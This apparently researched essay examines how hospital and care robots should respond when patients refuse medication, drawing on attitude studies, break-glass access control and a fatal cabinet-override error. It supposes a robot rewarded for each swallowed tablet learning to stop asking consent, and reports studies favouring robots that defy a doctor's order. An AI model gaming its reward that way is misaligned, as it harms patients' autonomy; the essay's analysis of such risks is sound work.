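On a ward, the Andersons' rule would work better for deciding whom to alert than for deciding whether to alert anyone. Ruth's nurse needs to know about every missed dose, if only to keep the medication record accurate. The robot could use the rule to decide which refusals also justify calling a physician.

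### Objections and a reply

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the rule rests on ethicists' intuitions. Irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists' intuitions are more reliable. They acknowledge that their evidence on ethicists is indirect. It mainly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior.

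They also argue that autonomy can't have a stable score. Suppose a company sends an innocent manager to prison to please its shareholders. If one shareholder gains, a score of −2 for violating her autonomy might outweigh the benefit. If 10,000 gain, the score would have to be −10,001, although the wrong done to her is the same. The medication robot avoids this problem because only the patient benefits. The problem would return if the scores included the time a quick "yes" saves for staff and other patients.

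Hooker and Kim's third objection is that notifying someone does not violate a patient's autonomy. The patient may prefer that the physician not know, but the message doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. It would interfere only if it had consequences, such as a loss of privileges. Even then, they see no violation if the patient gave informed consent beforehand and had a realistic alternative.

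This is persuasive about the message itself, but on a ward a message usually brings back a nurse, then a doctor, and the patient has to defend the decision to each of them. Advance consent is also doubtful when someone needs a care home place and every home nearby uses the same robot.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) questions whether machines need to make moral decisions at all. It gives the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. Corti works in life-and-death situations, but the operator decides what to do. A medication robot could similarly report every refusal and leave the judgement to a nurse.

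In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons replied to Van Wynsberghe and Robbins but not to Hooker and Kim. They agree that people should stay involved where the ethics is in dispute, and say that a machine should not act autonomously in a field where ethicists disagree about what it should do. They add that people can inspect their rule and trace each part to the cases behind it. If a patient asks for a fourth glass of wine, the Andersons would have the robot take account of the doctor's instructions, which might be to call if the patient starts drinking heavily.

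The reply makes the rule easier to check, but it doesn't show that the ethicists' verdicts were right. It also doesn't resolve Hooker and Kim's point that declining to choose is itself a choice. A robot that does nothing after a refusal has in effect chosen not to notify. Reporting to a nurse is a better default than doing nothing, provided the nurse then respects the patient's answer.

### What staff do when patients refuse

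Staff don't always respect a patient's refusal. *Using consentless practices on medical wards* (Björk, Juth and Godskesen, 2026) reports on focus groups with 37 staff, mainly nurses, at two Swedish hospitals. Swedish law generally forbids treating physical illness without the patient's valid consent, and nobody else can consent for the patient. Yet the participants said they and their colleagues gave care without consent "all the time".

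Most of their examples did not involve force. Staff hid medicines in food or falsely told patients that the doctor had ordered something. Two nurses described keeping patients out of bed by claiming that no colleague was free to help them back. An assistant would agree to skip the shower and use only deodorant, ask the patient to hold the shower handle for a second, and then start washing them. Sometimes staff avoided asking, because "here is what we'll do" worked better than "do you want this?" But they also held patients down to insert catheters and feeding tubes.

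Participants said that staff sometimes compelled even competent patients to do exercises or have a urinary catheter. The study can't show how common this is, because it relies on group discussions with staff recruited through ward managers. Björk and colleagues think care without consent isn't always wrong, since patients who can't consent still need treatment.

Staff learned these methods by watching colleagues, and a "good example" was one that got the patient to comply. A robot trained on recordings of experienced nurses could learn the same methods. Even without such recordings, a robot rewarded for every tablet swallowed might learn to skip asking, because patients refuse less often when they aren't asked.

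Persistence is the method that would suit a robot best. Participants said a "no" was often not final and it was worth trying again later. This can be considerate, since Daniel may be lucid in the morning and Maria may be less frightened after lunch. But staff admitted they couldn't always tell whether a patient had changed her mind or only wanted the nagging to stop. A robot can keep asking long after a nurse would have had to see to someone else. Designers should therefore limit how often a robot may repeat a request, and have it report the earlier refusals along with the final "yes".

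Some families would welcome pressure from a robot. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a study of people caring for relatives with dementia. These caregivers found it hard to restrict someone they loved, so they wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make their relative exercise or take medication.

Developers can make a robot less likely to apply such pressure by changing what counts as success. For example, if Ruth hears the risks and still declines her tablet, the robot would complete its task by returning the tablet to the pharmacy.

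## What do people think a robot should do when staff and patient disagree?

A patient with capacity can legally refuse medicine her doctor wants her to take, but people may still disagree about what the robot that brought it should do. They might want it to leave at once, argue with her, call the nurse or carry out the doctor's order. Researchers have mostly studied these expectations by asking people to read a short story about a refusal and judge what the nurse or robot did next. The participants are rarely patients, and most of the robots are imaginary.

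### Interviews with care home residents

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began the research for *Moral psychology of nursing robots* by interviewing people who might well meet a care robot. Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist spoke with 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, at nine care homes in southern Finland. Each resident heard a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force.

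Most felt aversion, fear or unease, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to her. Many focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few of the residents who needed the most care were slightly less troubled and supposed they would get used to anything.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others said a human could at least explain herself or show empathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. Nurses have a duty to question orders in this way, but a robot will do so only if someone designs it to.

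About two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication. Many weren't sure who should ultimately answer for it but were adamant that the robot should not. Since all 30 heard the version with force, nobody knows whether they would have preferred a robot that disobeyed the doctor.

### A doctor's order to use force

The next four experiments did include a disobedient robot. In the story, set in a Finnish hospital in 2035, a patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it, but Lena knows from experience that it isn't essential. In other versions, Lena is an advanced robot and knows this from a database. Lena then either forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the physician and respects the refusal.

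Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about the nurse's conduct from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One statement was that the conduct was morally right, and others were that it was necessary, insensitive or inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, where a higher score meant more approval.

Participants gave higher scores to nurses who respected a patient's refusal of medication than to nurses who used force. They judged forced medication more harshly when the nurse was a robot than when the nurse was human. When the nurse respected the refusal, the robot and the human generally scored about the same.

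In the table, partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that the nurse's decision explains, leaving aside variation explained by the other factors.

| Setting | Participants | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force | Effect of the decision (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 points | 0.07 |
| Online | 981 | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent | 0.03 |
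| Library in Helsinki | 268 | Patient alive or dead the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead | 0.10 |
| Online | 500 | Doctor human or AI | About 0.7 on average | 0.17 |

Laakasuo and colleagues report a difference of 1.44 for the last experiment. This appears to be the sum of the gaps for the human doctor and the AI doctor, judging by the accompanying test statistic, so the table gives the average of the two. The paper also reports a total of 2,150 participants, although the four samples add up to 1,884 after exclusions.

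In these experiments, the preference for respecting a patient's refusal was clearer for robots than for human nurses. When the story described the human nurse as incompetent, participants approved of her more if she obeyed the doctor and used force. When the patient died the next day, they approved of her two possible decisions about equally. In another study, 403 people recruited mainly through Finnish student unions had no overall preference, but they favoured obedience when the human nurse was unpopular with her colleagues.

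### Why did the robot score worse?

One possible reason is that people think robots are bad at nursing. The second experiment tested this by describing the nurse either as precise and admired by colleagues or as someone who kept making mistakes. In both cases, participants rated the robot lower than the human for using force, so doubts about its competence can't be the whole explanation.

The third experiment varied the patient's outcome. In one ending the patient's health stayed the same, and in the other the patient died the next day from a sudden illness. The story didn't link the death to the medicine or to the lack of it, but participants still gave lower scores to whatever the nurse had done when the patient died. Philosophers call this effect moral luck. The gap between scores for robot and human nurses remained after either ending.

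The last experiment replaced the human doctor with an advanced AI. The gap appeared under both the human and the AI doctor, which suggests that people weren't objecting only to a machine taking orders from a machine. Participants approved more of disobedience when the order came from the AI, and they approved most of the robot that defied the AI doctor.

Other explanations are possible. Participants may have expected a robot to hurt someone it was holding down, which can't be tested with an unrelated death the next day. The wording also differed. Lena, the human, "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" it. The ten statements also included the words "inhumane" and "insensitive", which may seem to fit a robot partly because it is a machine.

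Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. But Lena, the robot in the story, could only use force or defy the doctor. It did not have the option to stop, report the refusal and wait for someone to assess the patient. Participants may have approved of its disobedience mainly because the alternative was force. The story also makes disobedience easier to accept by describing the medicine as dispensable. Participants were not asked about a patient who would die without it.

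Approval also doesn't show who was right. The patient was in involuntary treatment, where the law may allow staff to treat someone who objects, but the story doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the law allowed it in this case. And people don't always act on the views they express about such stories, as Hofling's overdose experiment suggested.

### When the robot only insists

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story so that nobody used force. Lena, a human or robot nurse, is caring at home for a woman who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, and then either respects her decision or tells her she will have to take it. The 524 participants were mostly in Brazil and Portugal.

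| Rating from 1 to 7 | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found Lena more acceptable and much warmer when she respected the refusal, but slightly more competent and trustworthy when she insisted. The difference in warmth was by far the largest. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena had explained the benefits of the medicine. When she had warned about the harm of missing it, participants trusted her equally whether she insisted or gave way.

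The competence score included how confident Lena seemed, and someone who tells a patient what she has to do may well seem confident. A manufacturer that adjusted its robot to score well on competence and trust could still produce one that doesn't accept a patient's refusal.

In this study participants found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the human's, even when it insisted, though they held the human more responsible (4.44 against 3.30). The robot's poor scores in the Finnish stories may therefore have depended on physical force. That is only a suggestion, because the two studies also differed in country, setting and wording, and Soares and colleagues didn't have Lena defy a doctor.

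Only 11.5% of their participants said they had ever needed care themselves, which may matter. In another experiment with imagined nursing home situations, people unaffected by care dependency expected to feel worse with a robot than with a human caregiver, while people already affected by it showed no such difference.

### How hard may the robot push?

A robot has many options between accepting a patient's refusal at once and using force. It could ask again, inform a doctor, or cut off the patient's entertainment until she gives in. In an earlier survey cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, 223 people in the United States read about Annie, who refuses a medicine that would prevent an illness. For each of eight illnesses, they chose which of 12 robot actions they would permit.

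Respondents largely accepted a robot that repeated its request, and they rejected one that physically restrained Annie, whatever the illness. They found doing nothing less acceptable than taking the mildest step. For the most serious illnesses, including acute schizophrenia and severe depression, they also largely accepted the robot recording the refusal and telling a doctor or someone Annie trusted. They disagreed most about taking away some of her freedom in those cases.

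A developer could turn the areas of agreement into rules, but whether Annie may refuse depends on her decision-making capacity, not on what strangers agree about or how serious her illness is. The survey also doesn't establish how many times the robot may ask.

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) talked to 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would find residents, remind them about therapy and guide them to the therapy room. Most of the discussion was about how it should behave in future, but some residents also saw a robot demonstrate parts of the job.

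All the groups thought a resident should be free to refuse a therapy session. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try persuasion before accepting the refusal. One relative said it "should motivate but not decide". Two relatives thought respect should be mutual, and one of them wanted the robot to show some authority, provided it was polite. The residents' difference from the other groups matters because they are the people the robot would be persuading, but the study included only five of them, so it may be chance that none asked for persuasion.

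A therapist said that staff always try at least twice and judge from the resident's reaction whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. If it can't, programming it to ask twice would make it persist as staff do without being able to judge when to stop.

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) found more unease about a persistent robot. The study drew on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain, with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers. In one of its stories, Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers, needs to walk more. Her robot keeps suggesting a walk to the window. She ignores it, then tells her nurse that she is moving around more.

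Participants generally accepted that people might try to persuade Marie, but thought the robot should give up after a while. Some liked that it would never get tired or discouraged. Others worried that it would wear her down until she complied, or that she might get dehydrated if it refused to fetch a drink she could have fetched herself. One participant found the nagging "very Big Brother-ish", because the robot might also record that she hadn't moved.

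People can be manipulative too. In another story, Frank, a retired angler, doesn't want to join an online fishing forum. One participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button on his robot so that he would see the forum as if by chance. This trick would leave Frank less able to refuse than an open argument would, much as the Swedish nurses left patients less able to refuse by avoiding asking for their consent.

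### Does it matter who owns the robot?

A patient may also want something that staff think is bad for her. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, which studies the ethics and design of robots. The poll described two cases and received 325 responses. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, asks her care robot for a drink although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food. Both need help with everyday tasks.

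More than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient's own robot changed to "never" when it belonged to someone else. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

Hospital patients don't normally own the robots on their ward. If the same attitudes carried over to hospitals, people would expect those robots to follow medical advice more often than a robot bought for the home. But Emma and Jack are asking for something, whereas Ruth, who declined her blood-thinning tablet, wanted the robot not to do something. A robot may have good reason to refuse Emma's request for whisky, but it wouldn't be entitled to give Ruth the tablet just because the hospital owns it. Emma also can't fetch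 a drink herself, so her robot's refusal may in practice stop her drinking, which her doctor's advice couldn't do.

The focus groups in Draper and Sorell settled some disputes by considering what the robot's job was rather than who owned it. Participants who saw it as a servant expected it to do as it was told, while those who saw it as a health worker held it to professional standards. When an older man in one story used his robot to play poker online, a participant compared this to a nurse suggesting a game. A ward robot that brings both medicines and snacks could do both jobs within five minutes, so "servant" and "health worker" would have to apply to each task rather than to the robot as a whole.

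Other participants thought that someone who had agreed to have the robot before it arrived should accept what it did. One older participant said this applied only if nobody had made her choose between the robot and going into care. Patients admitted to a ward with robots may have no choice about having them, so their agreement is harder to assume. Several poll responses also leaned towards compromise. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor should program the robot together, and another that the robot should object once or twice and then obey.

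### Staff, residents and safety

Safety was the main reason people gave for overruling a resident. At the Swiss home, some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone. A caregiver objected that "safety comes first", because some of them couldn't judge the danger and staff might not be able to find them afterwards. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend a compromise in which the robot discusses the risk, accepts the resident's decision and notifies staff, who can step in if necessary. This gives the resident a real choice only if staff don't automatically escort them whenever the robot sends a notification.

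The case of Louis, the man who played poker, is similar. He is 75 and falls about once a week. He once lay on the floor for several hours after a fall, but he still doesn't want his robot to alert his family every time he falls. Older participants tended to think that an older person's wishes should prevail if no compromise was possible. Family carers relied on persuasion and accepted that it might fail. Paid carers were generally the least willing to give way, and one called the alert "the bare minimum" for supporting Louis at home.

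Part of their concern was fairness, because time carers spend with Louis is taken from the other people they look after. That is a legitimate reason to limit what a care service promises him, but it doesn't show that he is incapable of deciding whether to accept the risk. A robot's designer should keep fairness to others separate from the question of whether Louis can decide for himself.

Medical staff and caregivers don't always agree with each other either. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research by Kim and colleagues, who gave both groups two dilemmas about a care robot. When an older person ignored the robot's reminders to take medicine, the groups reached similar decisions. They disagreed when the person asked the robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it used a camera to detect falls. Medical staff wanted it to stop immediately, while caregivers thought watching was part of their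 duty. Kim and colleagues used the answers to design a system that analyses a person's joint positions and doesn't store the camera images.

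## How can staff get past a permission rule in an emergency?

The patient in bed 9 has a severe allergic reaction while Ben, her nurse, is at lunch. A robot beside the bed has her prescribed adrenaline in its drawer. Anna, who is on duty, tells it to open the drawer, but it refuses because only the patient's own nurse may take her medicines. The rule is sensible on most days, but here it could kill the patient by delaying her treatment.

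Hospitals first dealt with this problem in patient records. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues that in a crisis, clinicians' access to information matters more than its privacy. Break-glass access lets clinicians override a refusal on their own judgment and records that they did so. The name comes from breaking glass to open a fire door in an emergency. All the evidence below on how well it works comes from record systems, not robots.

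### A third answer

A role-based system normally gives one of two answers, grant or deny. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third for people who lack a permission but may take it in an emergency. They called the model BTG-RBAC, for "break the glass". They were introducing it at a Portuguese healthcare institution to protect genetic information, which the law restricts to a small group of professionals. An override goes through six steps:

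1. **Refusal.** Someone asks for a record, and the system finds that none of their roles gives access to it.
2. **Offer.** If the policy lets this person override the refusal, the system offers the choice and warns that they will have to answer for it.
3. **Confirmation and reason.** The person accepts or declines. In an earlier design for a hospital in Porto, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, the system froze until the user had decided and chosen a reason.
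4. **Access.** The record opens without anyone else's approval.
5. **Obligations.** The system does whatever the policy attaches to an override, such as logging it and emailing the person's manager.
6. **Reset.** The glass stays broken until a reset, which the policy might schedule for 30 minutes later.

Before this, Porto's doctors could get past the access rules by walking into the medical records room and reading whatever was there. The hospital could punish them only if someone saw them and thought it suspicious.

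In *Break the Glass policies*, a 2009 message to the committee behind the policy language XACML, Chadwick reported that nearly half of the doctors in the Porto trials declined the offer to override. The warning probably stopped some of them from opening records they didn't need. It may also have deterred others who had a good reason to open them, and the figure doesn't separate the two groups.

Ferreira and Lenzini (2016), in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation*, write the decision formally. Let π be the set of permissions that people hold, and let BTG(*p*) be permission to break the glass on *p*. Person *u* may do *p* exactly when

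**(*u*, *p*) ∈ π, or *u* agrees to break the glass and (*u*, BTG(*p*)) ∈ π.**

For the drawer at bed 9, Ben holds *p* and Anna could hold BTG(*p*). A visitor would hold neither, so he couldn't open it by declaring an emergency. A locum without a login couldn't open it either, because break-glass access overrides the permission check but still requires the system to know who *u* is. The rule that stops Anna depends on her relationship to the patient as well as her role, but Brucker and Petritsch's *Generic Break Glass* adds the same kind of override to systems with such conditions.

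In the 2009 model, once one doctor has broken the glass, others with the same role can open the record without any obligations until the reset. Ferreira and Lenzini think this invites abuse, so in their version each person has to break the glass themselves. Davis (2011), in *BTG comment*, reproduces a question from Paul Tyson, another participant in the XACML discussions, about whether one "glass" covers a single request, a class of people or a class of resources. The scope matters because if Anna's override unlocked every drawer for every nurse, the next nurse could take an opioid without giving a reason.

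### Lending a permission beforehand

Ben could have avoided the problem by lending Anna his permission before lunch. This is called delegation, and it can be either a grant, where Ben keeps the permission too, or a transfer, where he gives it up until he takes it back. A transfer may be safer for a medicine robot, because two nurses who both hold the permission could each send for the same dose.

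Delegation works only if someone foresees the need. Ferreira and Lenzini give the example of Dr John, who is travelling when his patient Rachel learns that she has tested positive for HIV. If Dr John gives Dr Mario, who sometimes stands in for him, permission to break the glass, Dr Mario can open Rachel's results at any time, even before she needs him. Dr John could instead let his assistant, Michel, transfer access to Dr Mario, but then Michel could transfer it whenever she liked.

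Ferreira and Lenzini's solution combines the two methods. Michel has to break the glass to make the transfer, so the system records it as an exception. She can't read the results herself, and Dr Mario gets access only after she makes the transfer. On a ward, the charge nurse could do the same with Ben's permissions if he had to leave suddenly.

### What the rules require

The HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) requires American hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, but lets them choose the method. They must also give each user a unique name or number and be able to record and examine activity in their systems. The rule doesn't mention break-glass access or require a reason for each override. It protects electronic health information, so it doesn't determine who may open a robot's drawer or move a patient.

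In Norway, *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff who give themselves emergency access to document why, and the organization must follow up each case as a nonconformity. If a patient's life and health are at stake, staff may open information that the patient has asked the hospital to block.

### When the exception becomes routine

Ferreira and colleagues worried in 2006 that managers would receive too many notices to bother checking them. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, found a similar problem in the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was impractical to audit for misuse because it was huge and many entries gave only a preset or uninformative reason.

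*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis by Hystad (2014), reports that Norwegian electronic patient record systems typically had one override for emergencies and another for legitimate needs that the access rules had failed to cover. It cites an analysis by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff used the second override at least 54,096 times in one month.

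At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff used this kind of override for about 15% of the documents they opened. A third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the override irritating and the other half said people get used to it. The second answer is more worrying, because staff who see a warning every day will stop reading it.

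Many of these users had a genuine need. In a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing a task. But 17.6% admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason. An auditor can't tell the two groups apart if both pick the same reason from a menu.

Magnussen and Stavik simulated the review work in a master's thesis and concluded that a large hospital could not review every override, and that even a few percent would be a very large job, so more auditors would not solve the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) tested programs that search the logs for abuse. The best precision was 0.998, meaning that almost everything flagged was abuse. But the researchers simulated the logs, and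 real snooping may look more like ordinary work.

Staff who tire of overriding a rule may also get it relaxed. In 2012, Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway introduced a system that based access on decisions about each patient's treatment. Staff found the exceptions cumbersome, and the hospital eventually gave them wider access than it had intended.

The reasons staff log for overriding a rule may be more useful for improving the rules than for catching misuse. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons to work out how staff could get the access they needed without an exception. If Anna had to override the robot's drawer every lunchtime, the ward should change how it records lunch cover.

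Hospitals can also require an override for fewer things. Some American health systems require one to open the record of any employee or employee's relative, so that colleagues don't look out of curiosity. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association advises against this blanket approach because the extra step takes clinicians' time away from patients. It recommends the step only for employees who request it.

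### Approval before access

In *Did You Break the Glass Properly?*, Al Amin, Shah and colleagues (2025) propose more checks instead. In their framework, a duty doctor who wants a patient's record must first convince a senior colleague that there is an emergency. Both sign the request digitally, and the doctor can open the record only from an emergency room or ambulance. The system then notifies the patient or an emergency contact.

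Independent reviewers later vote on whether the access followed the policy, and a tie between "compliant" and "non-compliant" counts as non-compliant. The person who asks, the person who approves, the log keeper and the reviewers must all be different.

Al Amin and colleagues measured the cost and speed of their software, but they did not test whether a doctor with a dying patient could find a senior colleague in time. Their software lets patients lock a record so that nobody can open it, even in an emergency, although patients must first discuss this with their healthcare providers. This puts the patient's earlier decision ahead of saving the patient's life, which is the priority under Norway's rule.

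### What changes with a robot?

Hystad notes that most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, deny access when in doubt, whereas patient record systems allow it. A hospital robot belongs in both groups because it may be carrying a drug that could save a patient's life and may also be able to break her arm.

Little research on break-glass access deals with machines that touch people. Al Amin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Loos that found no comprehensive break-glass system for medical devices. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from how break-glass access works for patient records, and does not describe a tested design.

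Reviewing an override afterwards works mainly as a deterrent. A manager can't make a doctor forget a patient's HIV result, but a doctor who expects to be questioned is less likely to look at it without a reason. With a robot, the greater danger is probably an honest mistake by someone in a hurry, such as taking the wrong drug or not noticing a trapped hand. The prospect of a review won't prevent that, and by the time of the review the patient may already have been hurt.

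An emergency override should also have limits. Anna may need to get past the rule that only Ben can open the drawer, but she shouldn't be able to switch off the sensors that stop the robot from hitting people. An emergency also doesn't entitle her to override a refusal by a patient who has the capacity to decide.

### Grading overrides by what staff can undo

A hospital could grade a robot's overrides by whether staff can undo the action before it does harm, and by how much harm a delay would do. If waiting is safe, the robot should simply find someone who has the permission. If it isn't, one of three grades could apply:

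- **Log only.** One identified member of staff confirms the override, the robot acts, and someone reviews it later. This suits urgent actions that staff can still undo.
- **Second person.** Another authorised person has to agree before the robot acts, by phone if necessary. This suits actions that are riskier or harder to undo, if the patient can wait a few minutes.
- **No remote override.** Nobody outside the room can get past the rule. This suits movements that could injure someone immediately, in a way that only a person at the bedside might foresee.

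| Action | Can staff undo it? | Cost of waiting | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | Yes, until someone gives it | Possibly the patient's life | Log only |
| Unlock an opioid for severe pain | Yes, until someone gives it | More minutes in pain | Second person |
| Bring emergency equipment to an infectious patient | Yes, by cleaning the robot before it goes elsewhere | Possibly the patient's life | Log only |
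| Bring supplies to a patient with a weak immune system | No, if the robot brings in an infection | Usually small | Second person |
| Start lifting a patient | No, if she falls or the sling injures her | Varies, but staff may have another way to move her | No remote override |

Unlocking a drug drawer is the easiest case, because Anna still has to read the label and decide to give the drug. But patients have died when that check failed after staff overrode a drug cabinet. The robot should therefore open only the compartment with the adrenaline, show the drug and dose on its screen, and message Ben. It should lock the compartment again as soon as Anna closes it.

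For the opioid, a pharmacist could check the same details remotely. If the pharmacist doesn't answer, the robot should try someone else on duty and tell the nurse it is still waiting, so she can get help another way. Neither grade would be safe if the robot opened its drawer directly to the patient, because no staff member would check the drug before the patient took it.

If an infectious patient's heart stops, a nurse should be able to call a robot with emergency equipment into the isolation room without anyone's approval. Driving the robot out again does not fully undo the entry, because it may carry an infection out with it. It should therefore stay out of other rooms until staff record that they have cleaned it. Lifting this restriction on a timer would be dangerous, because the robot would still be contaminated when the time ran out.

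Some isolation rooms protect a patient with a weak immune system from outside infections. Cleaning the robot after it leaves wouldn't protect her, so the nurse in charge should have to approve a routine delivery before the robot enters. If the patient's heart stops, staff will rush in anyway, so it makes little sense to keep the robot outside.

Moving a patient is the hardest case. Suppose a nurse sees on a camera that a resident has slid down in her chair, and tells a lifting robot to put her back in bed. The camera may not show that the sling has caught her arm. A second nurse on the same camera would miss it too, so a second approval would add little. Someone trained to use the lift has to go to the room, and could then override a rule that only the resident's assigned caregiver may use the lift, ideally with a colleague watching.

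Lowering a patient who is already in the air needs a different rule. If she is struggling to breathe, the trained person beside her must be able to lower her at once and explain later, because a request for approval might never reach anyone if the network is down.

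## What have overrides of medication cabinets done to patients?

A nurse who overrides the lock on a robot's drawer still has to check that she has the right drug. In 2017 a nurse in Nashville overrode a medication cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. The nurse had permission to use the cabinet and its override.

An automated dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled cupboard on a ward that releases medicines to staff who log in. Almost every American hospital uses them. The pharmacy decides which roles may take drugs, and the cabinet enforces that decision by opening or staying shut. This makes cabinets the closest long-running example of a machine that controls a physical act according to a person's role. Unlike a robot, a cabinet can't carry a drug to the wrong bed or injure anyone by moving. The evidence below comes from cabinets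 and similar hospital systems, so applying it to robots is an inference.

### What does an override skip?

The inspector general for American veterans' hospitals, VA OIG, explains in *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025) how nurses normally get drugs from a cabinet. A prescriber orders a drug, and a pharmacist checks it for allergies, unsafe doses and interactions with other drugs. Once the pharmacist approves it, the drug appears on the patient's list, or profile, in the cabinet. The nurse logs in, selects the patient and takes the drug, and the cabinet records the removal under that patient's name.

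An override lets the nurse take certain drugs that are not on the patient's profile, without a pharmacist's check. This can save vital minutes in an emergency, but it also widens the nurse's choice from the drugs approved for one patient to every drug on the hospital's override list. That wider choice caused the harm in the Nashville case.

### The death at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in her brain. Two days later she was alert and well enough to leave intensive care. Staff took her for a full-body scan, but she was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A physician ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The radiology nurse was uncomfortable giving it, so Murphey's nurse asked a colleague, RaDonda Vaught, to go to radiology and give it.

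A federal inspection report, CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), gives the times:

- **2.47 pm:** The cabinet's log shows the order for Versed.
- **2.49 pm:** A pharmacist approves it.
- **2.59 pm:** Vaught uses the override and takes out 10 mg of vecuronium.
- **3.29 pm:** Staff call the emergency team to radiology, where a transporter has found Murphey unresponsive.
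- **12.57 am:** Staff withdraw the ventilator, after doctors find signs of severe brain damage.
- **1.07 am:** Murphey dies.

The order's record gives the time as 3.00 pm, but the cabinet's log shows that the pharmacist approved the order ten minutes before Vaught took the wrong drug. Nobody recorded when she gave the injection or how much Murphey received.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, reconstructed the search in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. Vaught typed "VE" under Murphey's profile and got no results, because the cabinet was searching by generic name and Versed's is midazolam. She switched to the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which leaves patients conscious but paralyses their muscles, including those used for breathing, so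 they need a ventilator.

The pharmacist had already approved the right drug, so Vaught didn't have to wait for a check and could have found the drug by searching under another name. The override let her take drugs other than the one approved.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist's check | It covered the sedative, but the override released a different drug |
| Patient's profile | A search for the brand name found nothing |
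| Red warning on the override screen | It warned that overrides were for urgent orders, but not that the drug causes paralysis |
| Drug name on the vial | Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back and did not check the name |
| "Paralyzing agent" warning on the vial's cap | She missed or misunderstood it |
| Form of the drug | Versed is a liquid and vecuronium was a powder, but she did not recognise the mistake |
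| Second nurse's check | The cabinet did not require one |
| Barcode scan before the injection | The hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology |
| Observation afterwards | Vaught left for another task, and the radiology camera was not sharp enough to show breathing |

The evidence about the cabinet's warnings conflicts. The hospital's medication safety director testified that a pop-up and a label on the drug's pocket also identified paralysing drugs, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear* (2022). ISMP, working from the inspection report, found no specific precautions in place before staff could remove such a drug by override. If the director was right, Vaught missed more warnings than the table lists, which would suggest that adding another of the same kind would do little good.

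Patient Safety Solutions counts at least 19 points at which a different decision might have saved Murphey, most not solely under Vaught's control. Such points are easier to find after a death, but the list does show how much depended on one distracted person. Vaught was talking to a trainee about her next task while searching the cabinet.

### Prosecutors and safety experts disagree about blame

In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports. It acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. She had already lost her nursing licence, and the judge gave her three years' probation, according to WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation*.

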